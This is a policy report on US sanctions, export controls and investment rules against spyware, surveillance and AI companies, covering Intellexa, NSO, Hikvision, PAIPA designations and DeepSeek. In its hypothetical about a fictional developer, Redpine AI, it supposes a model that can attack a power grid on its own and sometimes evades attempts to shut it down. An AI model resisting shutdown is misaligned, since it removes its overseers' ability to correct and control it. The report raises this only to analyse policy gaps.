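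Eight weeks later, on February 26, 2026, a Greek court convicted Hamou, Dilian, Bitzios and the owner of Krikel, a Greek company that had bought Predator. Anadolu Agency's *"Intellexa" firmasının, casus yazılım programını Yunanistan devleti mercilerine sattığı iddiası* names all four. According to Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, they face up to eight years in prison for offenses including illegal access to computer systems, but the sentences are suspended while they appeal. The timing is awkward for Treasury, but the conviction doesn't prove that it was wrong about Hamou, since the hacking at issue took place years earlier and Hamou could have left since.

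The Greek case may cost Intellexa more than the frozen property did. In July 2026, eight victims sued the company and people linked to it for €1 million each, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026). Dilian denies committing any crime. The victims' lawyer said that month that Dilian had told an Israeli court that the sale to the Greek authorities was legal and that he was not responsible for what they did with Predator afterwards.

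### NSO Group was never blocked

The Commerce Department put NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, on the Entity List in November 2021, but OFAC never put it on the SDN List. Americans could therefore still lend it money, invest in it or buy it.

This was a much lighter measure on paper, but NSO's losses were much easier to see. Within weeks, the rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on its debt of about $500 million. In 2022, the American defense contractor L3Harris dropped its plan to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. That August, NSO cut about 100 jobs and its chief executive, Shalev Hulio, stepped down. A 2019 buyout had valued NSO at roughly $1 billion, but in 2025 a group of American investors took control for a reported tens of millions of dollars.

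The Entity List doesn't fully explain NSO's troubles. Journalists had exposed the abuse of Pegasus in July 2021, WhatsApp and Apple sued the company, and Israel sharply cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell hacking tools. Still, NSO was unusually vulnerable to official disapproval because it depended on Western lenders and hoped for an American buyer. Intellexa, which was smaller and more secretive, was less exposed in this way.

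The listing did not end the use of Pegasus either. Someone used it to hack Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek member of the European Parliament, while he sat on the committee investigating spyware, according to *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). That committee began work in 2022, after the listing. Hulio moved on to AI and cybersecurity but still worked with old NSO colleagues, according to *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware* (Gee, 2024).

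If NSO had been on the SDN List, the American investors who bought it in 2025 would have needed OFAC's permission. The lighter measure the US used instead, the Entity List, helped lower NSO's price and left Americans free to buy it.

### Vendors that work for their own government

Intellexa has to move money, equipment and staff across borders, which gives foreign banks and suppliers many chances to refuse its business. A company that works mainly for its own government is much less exposed to such refusals.

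Treasury blocked Wuhan Xiaoruizhi in March 2024, calling it a front for China's Ministry of State Security. Such a company has little business of its own to lose, and the ministry can set up another. On January 3, 2025, OFAC (2025) blocked Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity company, under the same cyber program it had used for Intellexa. Treasury accused Integrity of supporting a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American networks. Integrity is a real business listed in Shanghai, but it sells mainly to Chinese customers, who can pay it in yuan through Chinese banks.

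The European Union sanctioned two Russian facial-recognition companies, NtechLab and Tevian, in July 2023 over technology that Moscow used to find and detain protesters. There is little public evidence that either company lost its work for the city as a result. NtechLab had hoped to sell its software around the world, and the sanctions probably hurt those plans more than its business at home.

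## Why did Hikvision never receive full blocking sanctions?

Unlike Intellexa and Integrity Technology, which are small, Hikvision is the world's largest video surveillance company, with more than 57,000 employees and customers in over 180 countries, according to Memoori's *Hikvision 2026 Outlook* (2026). Ivan Kanapathy, a former China director at the National Security Council, told The Wire China in 2022 that US officials had considered blocking Hikvision since Trump's first term. No administration has blocked it or publicly explained why not. The most likely reasons are Hikvision's size and the risk of Chinese retaliation, but this is an inference.

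The Chinese state owned 42 percent of Hikvision in 2022. China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned electronics and defense group, controls the company. Dahlia Peterson, then a researcher at Georgetown University, described Hikvision's work in Xinjiang in The National Interest's *The Case for Applying Global Magnitsky Sanctions Against Hikvision*. In 2017 alone, Hikvision won five surveillance projects there worth $293 million. Its cameras monitored people inside and outside internment camps, and it helped build a policing app that recommends people for arrest or detention. Hikvision also marketed facial recognition that it claimed could tell Uyghurs from Han Chinese, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S. Sanctions on Hikvision Would Dangerously Escalate China Tech Tensions* (2022).

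### What the other measures cost Hikvision

Congress acted first by banning federal purchases of Hikvision's video equipment, in a law Trump signed on August 13, 2018. Hikvision complained to its partners that Congress had drafted the law hastily and left its scope unclear. The law also covered contractors that use the cameras, and the Pentagon needed a waiver to keep buying low-risk products from some of those contractors until September 2022. Hikvision lost government business, but private customers could still buy its cameras. In 2022, the research firm Top10VPN still counted 607,000 networks of Hikvision cameras in the United States.

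BIS put Hikvision on the Entity List in October 2019. The company warned that it might lose customers overseas but said it was large enough to cope, according to TechCentral's *Hikvision warns of client losses after US curbs* (2019). It also said that some American chips would be hard to replace, but that it could replace most other US parts with little effect on its products. Peterson cautioned that nobody outside the company could check this because its supply chain is opaque.

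The investment ban followed in November 2020, and Biden renewed it in June 2021. The ban probably cost Hikvision little. The company's shares trade in Shenzhen, and it has no obvious need to sell new ones, since it expected to pay shareholders 10.5 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) in dividends for 2025.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did the most damage to Hikvision's American business. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization to be sold in the United States, and in November 2022 the agency stopped authorizing new Hikvision video equipment. Hikvision could get an exemption only if the FCC approved a plan to keep its products away from government buildings, critical infrastructure and other sensitive sites, which the agency has never done. In 2024, a federal appeals court upheld the rules but threw out the agency's definition of "critical infrastructure".

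Dealers could still sell the older models. On June 26, 2026, the FCC restricted these too, as part of an import ban on more equipment from a group of Chinese manufacturers (AsiaOne, *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods*, 2026). For Hikvision, the ban applies only to cameras imported or sold for public safety, government facilities or other national security purposes, according to the FCC's *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026). The agency suspended the part on critical infrastructure until it has a new definition of the term. A restaurant owner could still buy an older Hikvision camera, and anyone who already had one could keep using it.

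Federal and state authorities continued to put pressure on Hikvision in other ways. In April, the FCC's *Notice of Violation* (2026) cited the company over invalid test reports for ten devices, most of which exceeded the limits on electrical interference. The distributors Resideo and ADI agreed to stop selling Hikvision products in Nebraska, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Hilgers secures commitment from Resideo and ADI to cease all*. From October 13, 2026, the FCC also banned new devices that contain smart components from companies on its security list. Smalley (2026), in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*, reports that the FCC first used this rule against two products with chips from a Huawei subsidiary. The rule could also keep Hikvision's technology out of other brands' products.

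Hikvision then confirmed that it would stop supplying cameras to the US market, according to Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2026), published on December 2. It may stay in the country to sell other products.

The effect of all this on the whole company is hard to see in its accounts. The figures for the last four years in the table come from Hikvision's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) and *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

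| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) | New restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 41.9 | 9.4 | None |
| 2018 | 49.8 | 11.4 | Federal procurement ban |
| 2019 | 57.7 | 12.4 | Entity List |
| 2020 | 63.5 | 13.4 | Trump's investment ban |
| 2021 | 81.4 | 16.8 | Biden's investment ban; FCC security list |
| 2022 | 83.2 | 12.8 | FCC stops authorizing new models |
| 2023 | 89.3 | 14.1 | None |
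| 2024 | 92.5 | 12.0 | None |
| 2025 | 92.5 | 14.2 | Canada closes Hikvision's local subsidiary |

Hikvision's revenue more than doubled between 2017 and 2025, but growth slowed sharply after 2021 and stopped in 2025. Revenue might have grown faster without the restrictions. Hikvision told shareholders that it faced "severe repression" in some foreign countries, but it also blamed changes in public spending and property investment in China, where it earns most of its money. Sales abroad held up better. They were about 22 billion yuan in 2021, or 27 percent of revenue, and 27.2 billion yuan in 2025, according to Hikvision (2026). The later figure covers only its main business, so the two may not be fully comparable.

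### The 2022 deliberation

The Financial Times reported on May 4, 2022 that the Biden administration was considering blocking sanctions on Hikvision. It would have used the Global Magnitsky program, which lets Treasury block foreigners over serious human rights abuse. Bloomberg confirmed the story with its own unnamed sources, one of whom said a final decision was unlikely that month. The National Security Council said it did not preview sanctions, and Hikvision said the report "remains to be verified".

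Peterson wrote that summer that the United States had briefed its allies about the idea. If so, officials had gone beyond an internal discussion, because a government has little reason to warn its allies about a measure it doesn't expect to use. But no draft designation has become public, and it is unclear whether Treasury's lawyers finished a case against Hikvision or whether the proposal reached the president.

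Treasury had never blocked a Chinese technology brand with customers around the world, or a large Chinese technology company for what it did inside China. Bloomberg wrote that Hikvision would be the first Chinese technology company on the SDN List, but Treasury had already blocked CEIEC, a state-owned electronics company, for helping Venezuela's government repress dissent.

### Treasury turns Congress down

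In March 2023, Michael McCaul and Gregory Meeks, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked Treasury to put Hikvision on the SDN List. They pointed out that the Commerce Department had already put the company on the Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang.

Treasury refused a request to sanction Hikvision. McCaul disclosed the refusal at a committee hearing in January 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Treasury Declined Request to Sanction Hikvision, Lawmakers Say*. He called Treasury's ability to refuse such requests "the weakness of the sanctions model". Treasury did not respond to the publication's request for comment.

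Andy Barr, a Republican from Kentucky, said Treasury had sent the chairman a "perfunctory letter". He wanted Congress to pass his Chinese Military and Surveillance Company Sanctions Act, which would have required the administration to decide every year whether to sanction companies on the Entity List and similar lists. Barr said Treasury would then have to tell Congress each year why it was not blocking Hikvision. The bill did not become law.

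The only record of the refusal comes from the lawmakers who received it, and it doesn't show what happened in 2022. Treasury may have rejected a block that year and later given McCaul the same answer, or the 2022 proposal may have stalled.

### Five possible reasons

The most obvious reason is that blocking sanctions would have harmed Hikvision's customers. Top10VPN found 4.8 million Hikvision camera networks outside China. The cameras would have kept working, because they belong to the people who bought them, but Americans could no longer have bought repairs or spare parts from Hikvision or received its software updates, and cameras without updates are easier to hack. Hikvision also had a California subsidiary with about 400 employees. Abroad, banks might have refused payments to the company, and Bloomberg noted that Hikvision's customers could have become targets of US action themselves.

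OFAC could have reduced much of this harm with a general license for maintaining cameras already in use. It gave Rusal's customers time in a similar way in 2018. The FCC also restricted sales while letting owners keep their cameras. Dealers told it they would suffer, and one said Hikvision accounted for all its revenue, but the FCC decided that national security mattered more. At least 22 of the comments it received followed the same template, probably the one Hikvision circulated in its *Important Notice to Our Partners* (2026). Concern for customers could explain a delay or a generous license, but it is a less convincing reason for never imposing blocking sanctions.

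Chinese retaliation would have been harder to prevent with a license. Because state-owned CETC controls Hikvision, Beijing would probably have seen a block as an attack on state property. Later events make fear of retaliation look reasonable. In October 2025, China answered tighter US export controls with sweeping limits on rare-earth exports, and Washington suspended one of its new rules the next month. Still, no official has said on the record that this risk stopped the block on Hikvision.

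The idea that allies resisted has less support. Many did depend on the cameras, and Top10VPN found that 65 percent of the British city councils it surveyed used Hikvision products. But in November 2022, the British government told its departments to stop installing Chinese-made surveillance cameras at sensitive sites. Canada went further on June 27, 2025, when it ordered Hikvision's local subsidiary to close on national security grounds. It also barred government bodies from buying or using the company's products, according to SecurityWeek's *Canada Gives Hikvision the Boot on National Security Grounds*.

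Hikvision said the Canadian order lacked a factual basis and reflected bias against Chinese companies. The surveillance research firm IPVM considered the order tougher than anything the United States had done, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Canada Orders Hikvision to Cease Operations, Cites National Security Concerns*. Canadians can still buy the cameras privately, and neither Canada nor Britain froze Hikvision's property. Both governments were willing to act against the company at home, but that is weak evidence of what allies told Washington in 2022. Allies may still have objected to US blocking sanctions that would have disrupted their own payments and suppliers.

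Diplomatic timing is a poor explanation for inaction that began under Trump, continued under Biden and has lasted into Trump's second term. Relations with China went through several crises in those years, and each was an opportunity to act. Timing does fit some of the dates. Biden met Xi Jinping in November 2022 and November 2023, and Treasury turned McCaul down at some point between March 2023 and January 2024, while both governments were trying to repair relations. But the administration also imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, a month before the first meeting.

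Officials may also have thought the existing measures were enough. This is plausible if they mainly wanted Hikvision out of American networks, because in May 2022 the FCC's new rules were only months away. It is much less plausible if they wanted to change what the company did in Xinjiang. Peterson wrote that earlier measures had not "moved the needle" there.

Hikvision's size and Beijing's likely response best explain why Treasury never fully blocked the company, because these factors applied under both presidents. They are also consistent with Treasury blocking Integrity Technology and Wuhan Xiaoruizhi, which had few foreign customers, so the sanctions disrupted little outside China.

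### Bateman against Peterson

Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment published the best-known case against blocking sanctions two days after the Financial Times story. He thought Hikvision arguably had the worst human rights record of any well-known Chinese technology company, and he expected the sanctions to hurt it badly and perhaps put it out of business. But he argued that this would not help the Uyghurs, because Beijing had kept to its policy in Xinjiang despite worldwide outrage.

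Bateman also worried that China might respond to blocking sanctions by freezing the assets of a large American company. Members of Congress would then demand more punishment and ask why SenseTime, Megvii, DJI and others accused of similar abuses were not on the SDN List. Companies on both sides might cut ties early to protect themselves, separating the two economies faster than Washington wanted. He preferred narrower measures, such as export controls on business software and heavy equipment that need regular support from their makers.

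Peterson thought blocking Hikvision could succeed where earlier Global Magnitsky sanctions had failed. Since 2020, Treasury had sanctioned Xinjiang officials, the region's police and a paramilitary organization that ran many of the camps under the program. Those targets may have had little business with the United States, and the camps kept operating. Hikvision earned more than a quarter of its revenue abroad, so sanctions could hurt its business. She wanted allies to impose the same sanctions and Washington to warn other Chinese companies that they could be next, since a rival could otherwise take over Hikvision's work in Xinjiang.

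Peterson wanted a warning close to the escalation that Bateman feared. They disagreed mainly about whether pressuring Hikvision would also pressure Beijing. Bateman has the stronger argument on this point, because a state-controlled company can hardly turn down police contracts in Xinjiang to protect its sales in Europe. Blocking Hikvision might have done more to deter private companies with foreign customers, but Chinese police could still have bought from suppliers that sell only in China.

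Nobody can test Bateman's main predictions, because the United States never blocked Hikvision. Some of what he feared happened anyway. In 2022, he noted that China had not yet put any company on its Unreliable Entity List, which it had created to punish foreign firms. In February 2023, China added two American arms makers to the list for selling weapons to Taiwan. Treasury's block on Integrity Technology in January 2025 is slight evidence against his fear that one block would lead to others, since no blocks on SenseTime, Megvii or DJI followed. But the comparison is weak because Integrity was much less important than Hikvision.

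Bateman was broadly right that the FCC's rules would shut Hikvision's new products out of the United States, although sales of older models continued for years. Peterson's doubts about the existing measures were also largely right. Hikvision's revenue was higher in 2025 than when she wrote, and the company reported "sustained, robust growth" in emerging markets. Its clearest loss, the American camera market, came from rules meant to protect US networks. Those rules do not stop it from selling cameras to the police in Xinjiang.

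## Which existing sanctions programs could reach a foreign AI developer?

Each sanctions program sets its own conditions, and none of the main programs lists dangerous AI as a ground for sanctions. The Global Magnitsky program, for example, covers only serious human rights abuse and corruption, so to block Hikvision under it in 2022, Treasury would have had to tie the company to serious human rights abuse. A foreign AI developer is therefore exposed mainly through factors such as whose secrets it uses, who its customers are and which country it works in.

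OFAC needs much less proof to sanction a company than a prosecutor needs to convict one. It must have "reason to believe" that the target meets the conditions for sanctions. Its staff compile a file, which may include press reports and classified intelligence. If the target sues, the judge decides whether the file reasonably supports the decision, and the government can show the classified parts to the judge alone.

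### Theft of trade secrets

PAIPA has come closest to the AI industry. The *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (U.S. Congress, 2023) covers four groups of foreigners:

- people and companies that knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets
- those that gave significant support to such a theft, including money
- entities that either of these groups owns or controls, or that act for them
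- chief executives and directors of companies in the first two groups

The theft must have happened on or after January 5, 2023, when the act became law. It must also have contributed to a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy or the economy, or be reasonably likely to cause one.

The act defines "knowingly" to include anyone who should have known, so an AI developer that hires a rival's engineer and never asks where his chip designs came from might qualify. The clause on support does not contain the word "knowingly", so investors could be exposed even if they had no reason to know of the theft. The act does not define "significant" theft. It takes its definition of a trade secret from criminal law, where the term means valuable information that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. That definition matters for Moonshot, which US officials accuse of distilling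 an American model, because distillation uses a model's answers, and answers that a company sells to its customers may not be secret.

Once the president has identified a company in a report to Congress, the act requires at least five of twelve listed sanctions. For individuals, it requires an asset freeze and a visa ban. The president can waive these sanctions in the national interest but must tell Congress why within 15 days.

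The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA) requires sanctions only after the president decides that someone qualifies. The first report was due in July 2023, and the first sanctions came in February 2026. The act expires in January 2030.

### The first case: Operation Zero

Peter Williams, a general manager at an American defense contractor, stole eight components of hacking tools that his employer sold only to the US government and selected allies. He sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 87 months in prison. Treasury identified the broker as Operation Zero of St. Petersburg, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

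On February 24, 2026, the State Department sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates under PAIPA. The department said Zelenyuk had set up the affiliate partly to get around sanctions on Russian bank accounts. None of the three had carried out the theft from the contractor, so the case showed that the government would use PAIPA against buyers and resellers.

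The department chose five measures for the two companies: an asset freeze, the $10 million cap on loans, and bans on foreign-exchange deals, bank transfers and American investment.

Treasury also blocked all three targets, and four other people and companies, under the cyber order it had used against Intellexa. That put them on the SDN List.

### The second case: Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

The State Department used PAIPA again on October 19, 2026, this time in a case involving AI. Linwei Ding, the founder of Shanghai Zhisuan, had taken thousands of pages of confidential material from Google about the hardware and software its data centers use to train large AI models, including some chip blueprints.

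IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) gives the grounds for each designation:

| Company | Role | Ground under PAIPA |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Zhisuan | Ding's startup | Knowingly took part in the theft or benefited from it |
| MiraclePlus | Incubator that gave Zhisuan seed money for a stake | Gave financial or other support connected to the theft |
| Phase I and Phase II | Venture funds that MiraclePlus manages | Ownership or control ties to MiraclePlus |
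| Zhiyuan Enterprise | Company that Phase I wholly owns | Ownership or control ties to MiraclePlus |

The MiraclePlus designation applies the act most broadly. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) points out that the State Department did not find that MiraclePlus took Google's files. Its link to the theft is also indirect, since it gave seed money to a startup whose founder stole the files at his old job. The department seems to read "support" broadly enough to cover an investor who funds the use of stolen secrets.

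The department imposed the same five measures as in February. It did not use the other seven available measures, which include a ban on federal contracts, visa bans for executives and placement on the Entity List. Placement on the Entity List might have added to the sanctions' effect, because the list also binds foreign resellers of American chips.

The freeze may have blocked very few assets. OFAC lists the two funds' other names as Miracle Plus RMB Fund I and II, which suggests that they raise and invest Chinese yuan. China's commerce ministry still called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News.

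#### Why a frozen company is not on the SDN List

OFAC froze the property of all five but put them on its menu-based list instead of the SDN list. A normal SDN listing would bar Americans from buying a company's goods, and PAIPA gives the government no power to restrict the import of goods. OFAC probably used the menu-based list because it can spell out the exception for imported goods there.

The exception is of little use to an AI company. The act defines goods as articles, materials, supplies and manufactured products, and excludes technical data. An American could import a robot from a sanctioned company, but a subscription to its AI model or a file of model weights would be hard to fit into that definition.

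Compliance departments that check only one list can miss companies placed on another. In March, King & Spalding advised companies to check their business partners against the updated SDN List. Companies that did so would have found Operation Zero, but anyone who checked only the SDN List in October would have missed Zhisuan and MiraclePlus.

Judging by its title, the first of the two general licenses carries over permissions already in the cyber sanctions rules, such as those for legal services. The second allows people until January 19, 2027 to wind down their dealings with MiraclePlus, its three related entities and certain companies they majority-own. EconoTimes reports that the second license does not cover Zhisuan, so Americans had to stop dealing with the startup at once.

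#### Ding's criminal case

The sanctions were imposed as the criminal case behind them was weakening. On January 29, 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he stole the material to benefit the People's Republic of China.

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts against former Google engineer Ding on August 20, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) describes, but the theft convictions stood. Economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that his conduct will benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria found too little evidence of that. No evidence at trial tied Ding's colleagues in China to the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former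 Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He was also fined $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, or $25,000 according to Business Today (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

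The acquittal does not undermine the sanctions, because PAIPA does not require any link to a foreign government. Timing could have been a bigger problem. Reuters reports that Ding joined Google in May 2019 and began stealing three years later, so some of the theft predated the act. The State Department specified that the theft it relied on occurred on or after January 5, 2023.

Ding is not among the five targets. PAIPA covers only foreign persons, and it counts anyone in the United States as a US person, even a Chinese citizen serving a prison sentence there.

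Before PAIPA was first used, the law firm Morgan Lewis asked how much proof of theft the government would need and whether a court would have to find theft first. The act doesn't require a court finding, but both times the State Department used it, the department waited until a criminal court had convicted the thief. If it continues to wait for convictions, sanctions under PAIPA will be slow, since Ding's case took 22 months from indictment to verdict. The act would also allow the department to move sooner on the basis of intelligence, but the department would have to defend that intelligence if the company sued.

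### Malicious cyber activity

Executive Order 13694 covers the theft of data for profit, which is the ground Treasury needed against Intellexa. It also covers hacking from abroad that disrupts critical infrastructure or interferes with elections. Joe Biden extended the order to ransomware attacks in January 2025.

An AI developer could meet these conditions in three ways. Its staff could hack someone, perhaps to steal a competitor's model. It could use trade secrets that it knows someone else obtained by hacking, which is a stricter test than PAIPA's "should have known". Or it could give material support to hackers, for instance by running a model without safeguards for a group that it knows breaks into American networks.

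Treasury has used the order against Chinese technology companies, though not against a major AI developer. It blocked Sichuan Juxinhe, a cybersecurity company, two weeks after it blocked Integrity Technology. Treasury linked Sichuan Juxinhe to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telecoms companies. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) also names Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai hacker involved in a hack of Treasury itself.

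### Human rights abuse

Donald Trump's Executive Order 13818 of December 2017 implements the Global Magnitsky program. It covers those who commit serious abuse and anyone who is complicit in it or materially assists it. The order does not define "serious", and the underlying 2016 statute requires "credible evidence".

A company that builds facial recognition for police in Xinjiang could easily fit this program. Treasury accused SenseTime of roughly this in 2021 but imposed only the investment ban. The developer of a general chatbot fits much less well. Treasury would need to connect the company to particular abuses, for example through a contract to sort detainees' messages. Police use of its model would be weak evidence on its own.

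### Weapons, Iran and Russia

Executive Order 13382, which George W. Bush signed in 2005, lets the government block foreigners whose activities have materially contributed to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, or of missiles that can carry them. It also covers activities that "pose a risk" of materially contributing, and support for anyone already blocked under it. Chinese suppliers are frequent targets of US weapons sanctions. In May 2025, the State Department sanctioned companies and people mainly in China and Hong Kong who were helping Iran make carbon fiber for its ballistic missiles, according to Iran Watch's *Imposing Sanctions on China- and Iran-based Entities and Individuals* (2025).

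Other orders allow the government to block companies that help Iran's armed forces in other ways. In May 2026, the State Department sanctioned several Chinese satellite-imagery companies for aiding Iran. One of them, Meentropy of Hangzhou, is better known by its brand name, MizarVision. Its software uses AI to find and label aircraft, ships and air defenses in satellite pictures much faster than human analysts could. But the sanctions were for helping Iran, so a company that labeled the same pictures by hand would have faced the same risk of being sanctioned.

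AI developers should probably worry more about this case than Zhisuan's. Any developer can refuse to use stolen files, but one that sells access to its model worldwide may not know which customers work for Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

Treasury can sanction Russian technology companies just for being in that industry, because Biden's Executive Order 14024 of April 2021 lets it block anyone who operates in the technology sector of the Russian economy. In June 2024, Treasury used this order against 12 senior figures at Kaspersky, the Moscow antivirus company, without having to show that any of them had hacked anyone. A similar order from 2017 covers North Korea's information technology industry. Treasury blocked Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, a year before the bank released its GigaChat AI models in 2023.

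No order gives Treasury the same power over China's technology sector as a whole.

### The investment ban and the COINS Act

The investment ban comes closest to covering Chinese AI developers, because it requires a link to defense or surveillance technology but no misconduct. But it restricts only trading in public securities.

The COINS Act of December 2025 allows the president to block a company from a "country of concern" that knowingly engages in significant operations in such a country's defense or surveillance technology sector. The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. Hikvision seems to qualify easily, so Treasury would no longer need to prove human rights abuse to block it.

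The words "significant" and "knowingly" make this test narrower than the one for the investment ban. A company that once sold a few cameras to a police station might qualify for the ban but probably wouldn't be blocked. An AI developer would have to do substantial business with the military or the surveillance industry to be blocked.

The COINS Act deals with AI directly in a separate part that limits American investment abroad. Treasury's existing investment rules, in force since January 2025, ban Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>24</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Many frontier models are above the general threshold. The ban depends on the model itself, regardless of any theft or who the customers are. However, these rules are not sanctions, and they include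 an exception for publicly traded shares.

Supporters say the investment rules already have an effect. In its February letter to Treasury, the House Select Committee on China claimed a "concrete victory" because Manus, a Chinese AI startup cut off from American money and technology, left China and Meta bought it. The committee may be right, but Manus also had ordinary commercial reasons to move closer to foreign customers.

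### A dangerous model from a company that has done nothing wrong

Suppose Redpine AI, the fictional Hangzhou developer, trains a model that US officials consider dangerous. In tests, the model can plan and carry out a cyberattack on a power grid without human help, and it sometimes evades attempts to shut it down. Redpine developed the model using its own research and chips it bought legally. The company has no military, police or Iranian customers.

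| Program | Does it reach Redpine? |
|---|---|
| Cyber order | No. Redpine has built something that could hack, but neither it nor its customers have hacked anyone. |
| PAIPA | No. Nobody stole a trade secret. |
| Global Magnitsky | No. Officials can't point to any abuse or corruption. |
| Weapons proliferation order | No, unless the danger involves weapons of mass destruction. |
| Iran-related orders | No. It has not helped Iran. |
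| Russia order | No. It would if Redpine were in Moscow. |
| Investment ban | No. Redpine does not work in defense or surveillance. |
| COINS Act block | No, for the same reason. |

The weapons order is the hardest of these to rule out. If Redpine's model could instead guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, the State Department could argue that selling access to it poses a risk of contributing to the spread of biological weapons. The order does not require that anyone has already built such a weapon. This would be a new reading of the order, which the government has used against suppliers of missile parts and money. Redpine would reply that a general-purpose model is no more a weapons program than a university library is. A court might well accept the government's reading, since courts give the government so much deference on national security, but the argument would not work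 for a model whose danger lies in hacking or in escaping human control.

An attack using Redpine's model could also expose the company to sanctions, though only after the harm was done. If criminals used the model to shut down a hospital, Treasury could accuse Redpine of giving them technological support. The company's position would be much worse if it had received warnings and kept serving the criminals.

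Few large Chinese developers are likely to have a record as clean as Redpine's. A single contract with a police department or an army research institute would give officials some grounds for action, although it might not be enough to justify blocking sanctions. The gap in existing programs is therefore widest for a young company with few customers or a developer in a friendly country.

Redpine could still face export and investment restrictions. BIS can put a company on the Entity List for activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, a test broad enough to cover a dangerous model. If Redpine were private, the investment rules would probably keep American venture funds out. The government could cut off Redpine's American chips and some of its funding, but it could not freeze the company's property or force Americans to stop paying for the model.

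### What a new order would have to say

The president could close the gap with an executive order under IEEPA. For a Chinese developer, the required national emergency might already be in place. Biden declared one in August 2023 over China's progress in sensitive technologies, including AI, as the basis for the investment rules, and a president could add blocking sanctions under it. For a developer in another country, such as the United Arab Emirates, the president would have to declare a new emergency and explain why the threat is "unusual and extraordinary" and comes mostly from abroad.

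Describing the target is the hard part. A limit on computing power would be simple to write, but it would cover many harmless models and miss a small one that is good at designing viruses. A test of what a model can do fits the danger better, but it requires access to the model. American officials can test a model that Redpine sells online, but if Redpine keeps the model to itself, they would have to rely on intelligence about what it can do.

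Capability alone would also be an awkward test, because American companies train models that are at least as capable. The order could instead cover foreigners who fail to take reasonable precautions when they develop or release a model that could cause mass casualties or cripple critical infrastructure. It would need to define "reasonable". The Pentagon lost in court to Luokung in 2021 partly because it read "affiliated" almost without limit, and a court could reject "dangerous AI" for the same reason.

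To be useful, the order would also have to cover suppliers, including cloud companies that knowingly rent computing power to Redpine, and investors who fund the training. It should also say how a company can get off the list, for instance by withdrawing the model or letting outside experts inspect its safeguards. Without a way off the list, Redpine would have little reason to cooperate. The order could not override IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, which may protect some published models.

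The president could do this without Congress by naming Redpine in an annex to the order, as Biden did with 59 companies in 2021. The block would take effect at the same time as the order.

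## How close has the United States come to sanctioning DeepSeek and Moonshot?

Export controls have come closer to China's frontier AI developers than OFAC's sanctions have. BIS put Zhipu, a Beijing developer now called Z.ai, on the Entity List in January 2025. A committee of US officials later approved adding DeepSeek to the list, but the Commerce Department had not published the decision when it became known in June 2026. Moonshot has faced public accusations from the White House and a general threat of sanctions from the Treasury secretary.

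### Zhipu, the developer already listed

BIS listed Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, saying their AI research advanced China's military modernization. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and that the listing would not materially affect its business because it had its own core technology.

Zhipu had little trouble raising money afterwards. In March 2025, funds backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested about 1.8 billion yuan (roughly $250 million) in the company. In January 2026 it went public in Hong Kong and raised about $560 million. Treasury had not put Zhipu under the investment ban, so Americans could legally buy the shares.

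The listing gave Zhipu a reason to move to Chinese hardware. The same January, it released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips. Its language models also kept improving. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. It was about as good at this as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described these results in a joint report with the House China committee and added that the US standards agency NIST considered Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released.

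The BIS listing did not stop Zhipu from reaching that level 20 months later, though Zhipu might have got there sooner with unrestricted access to American chips.

### The 2025 proposals on DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 rivaled OpenAI's best public models at a much lower reported cost, and DeepSeek's app topped Apple's US App Store.

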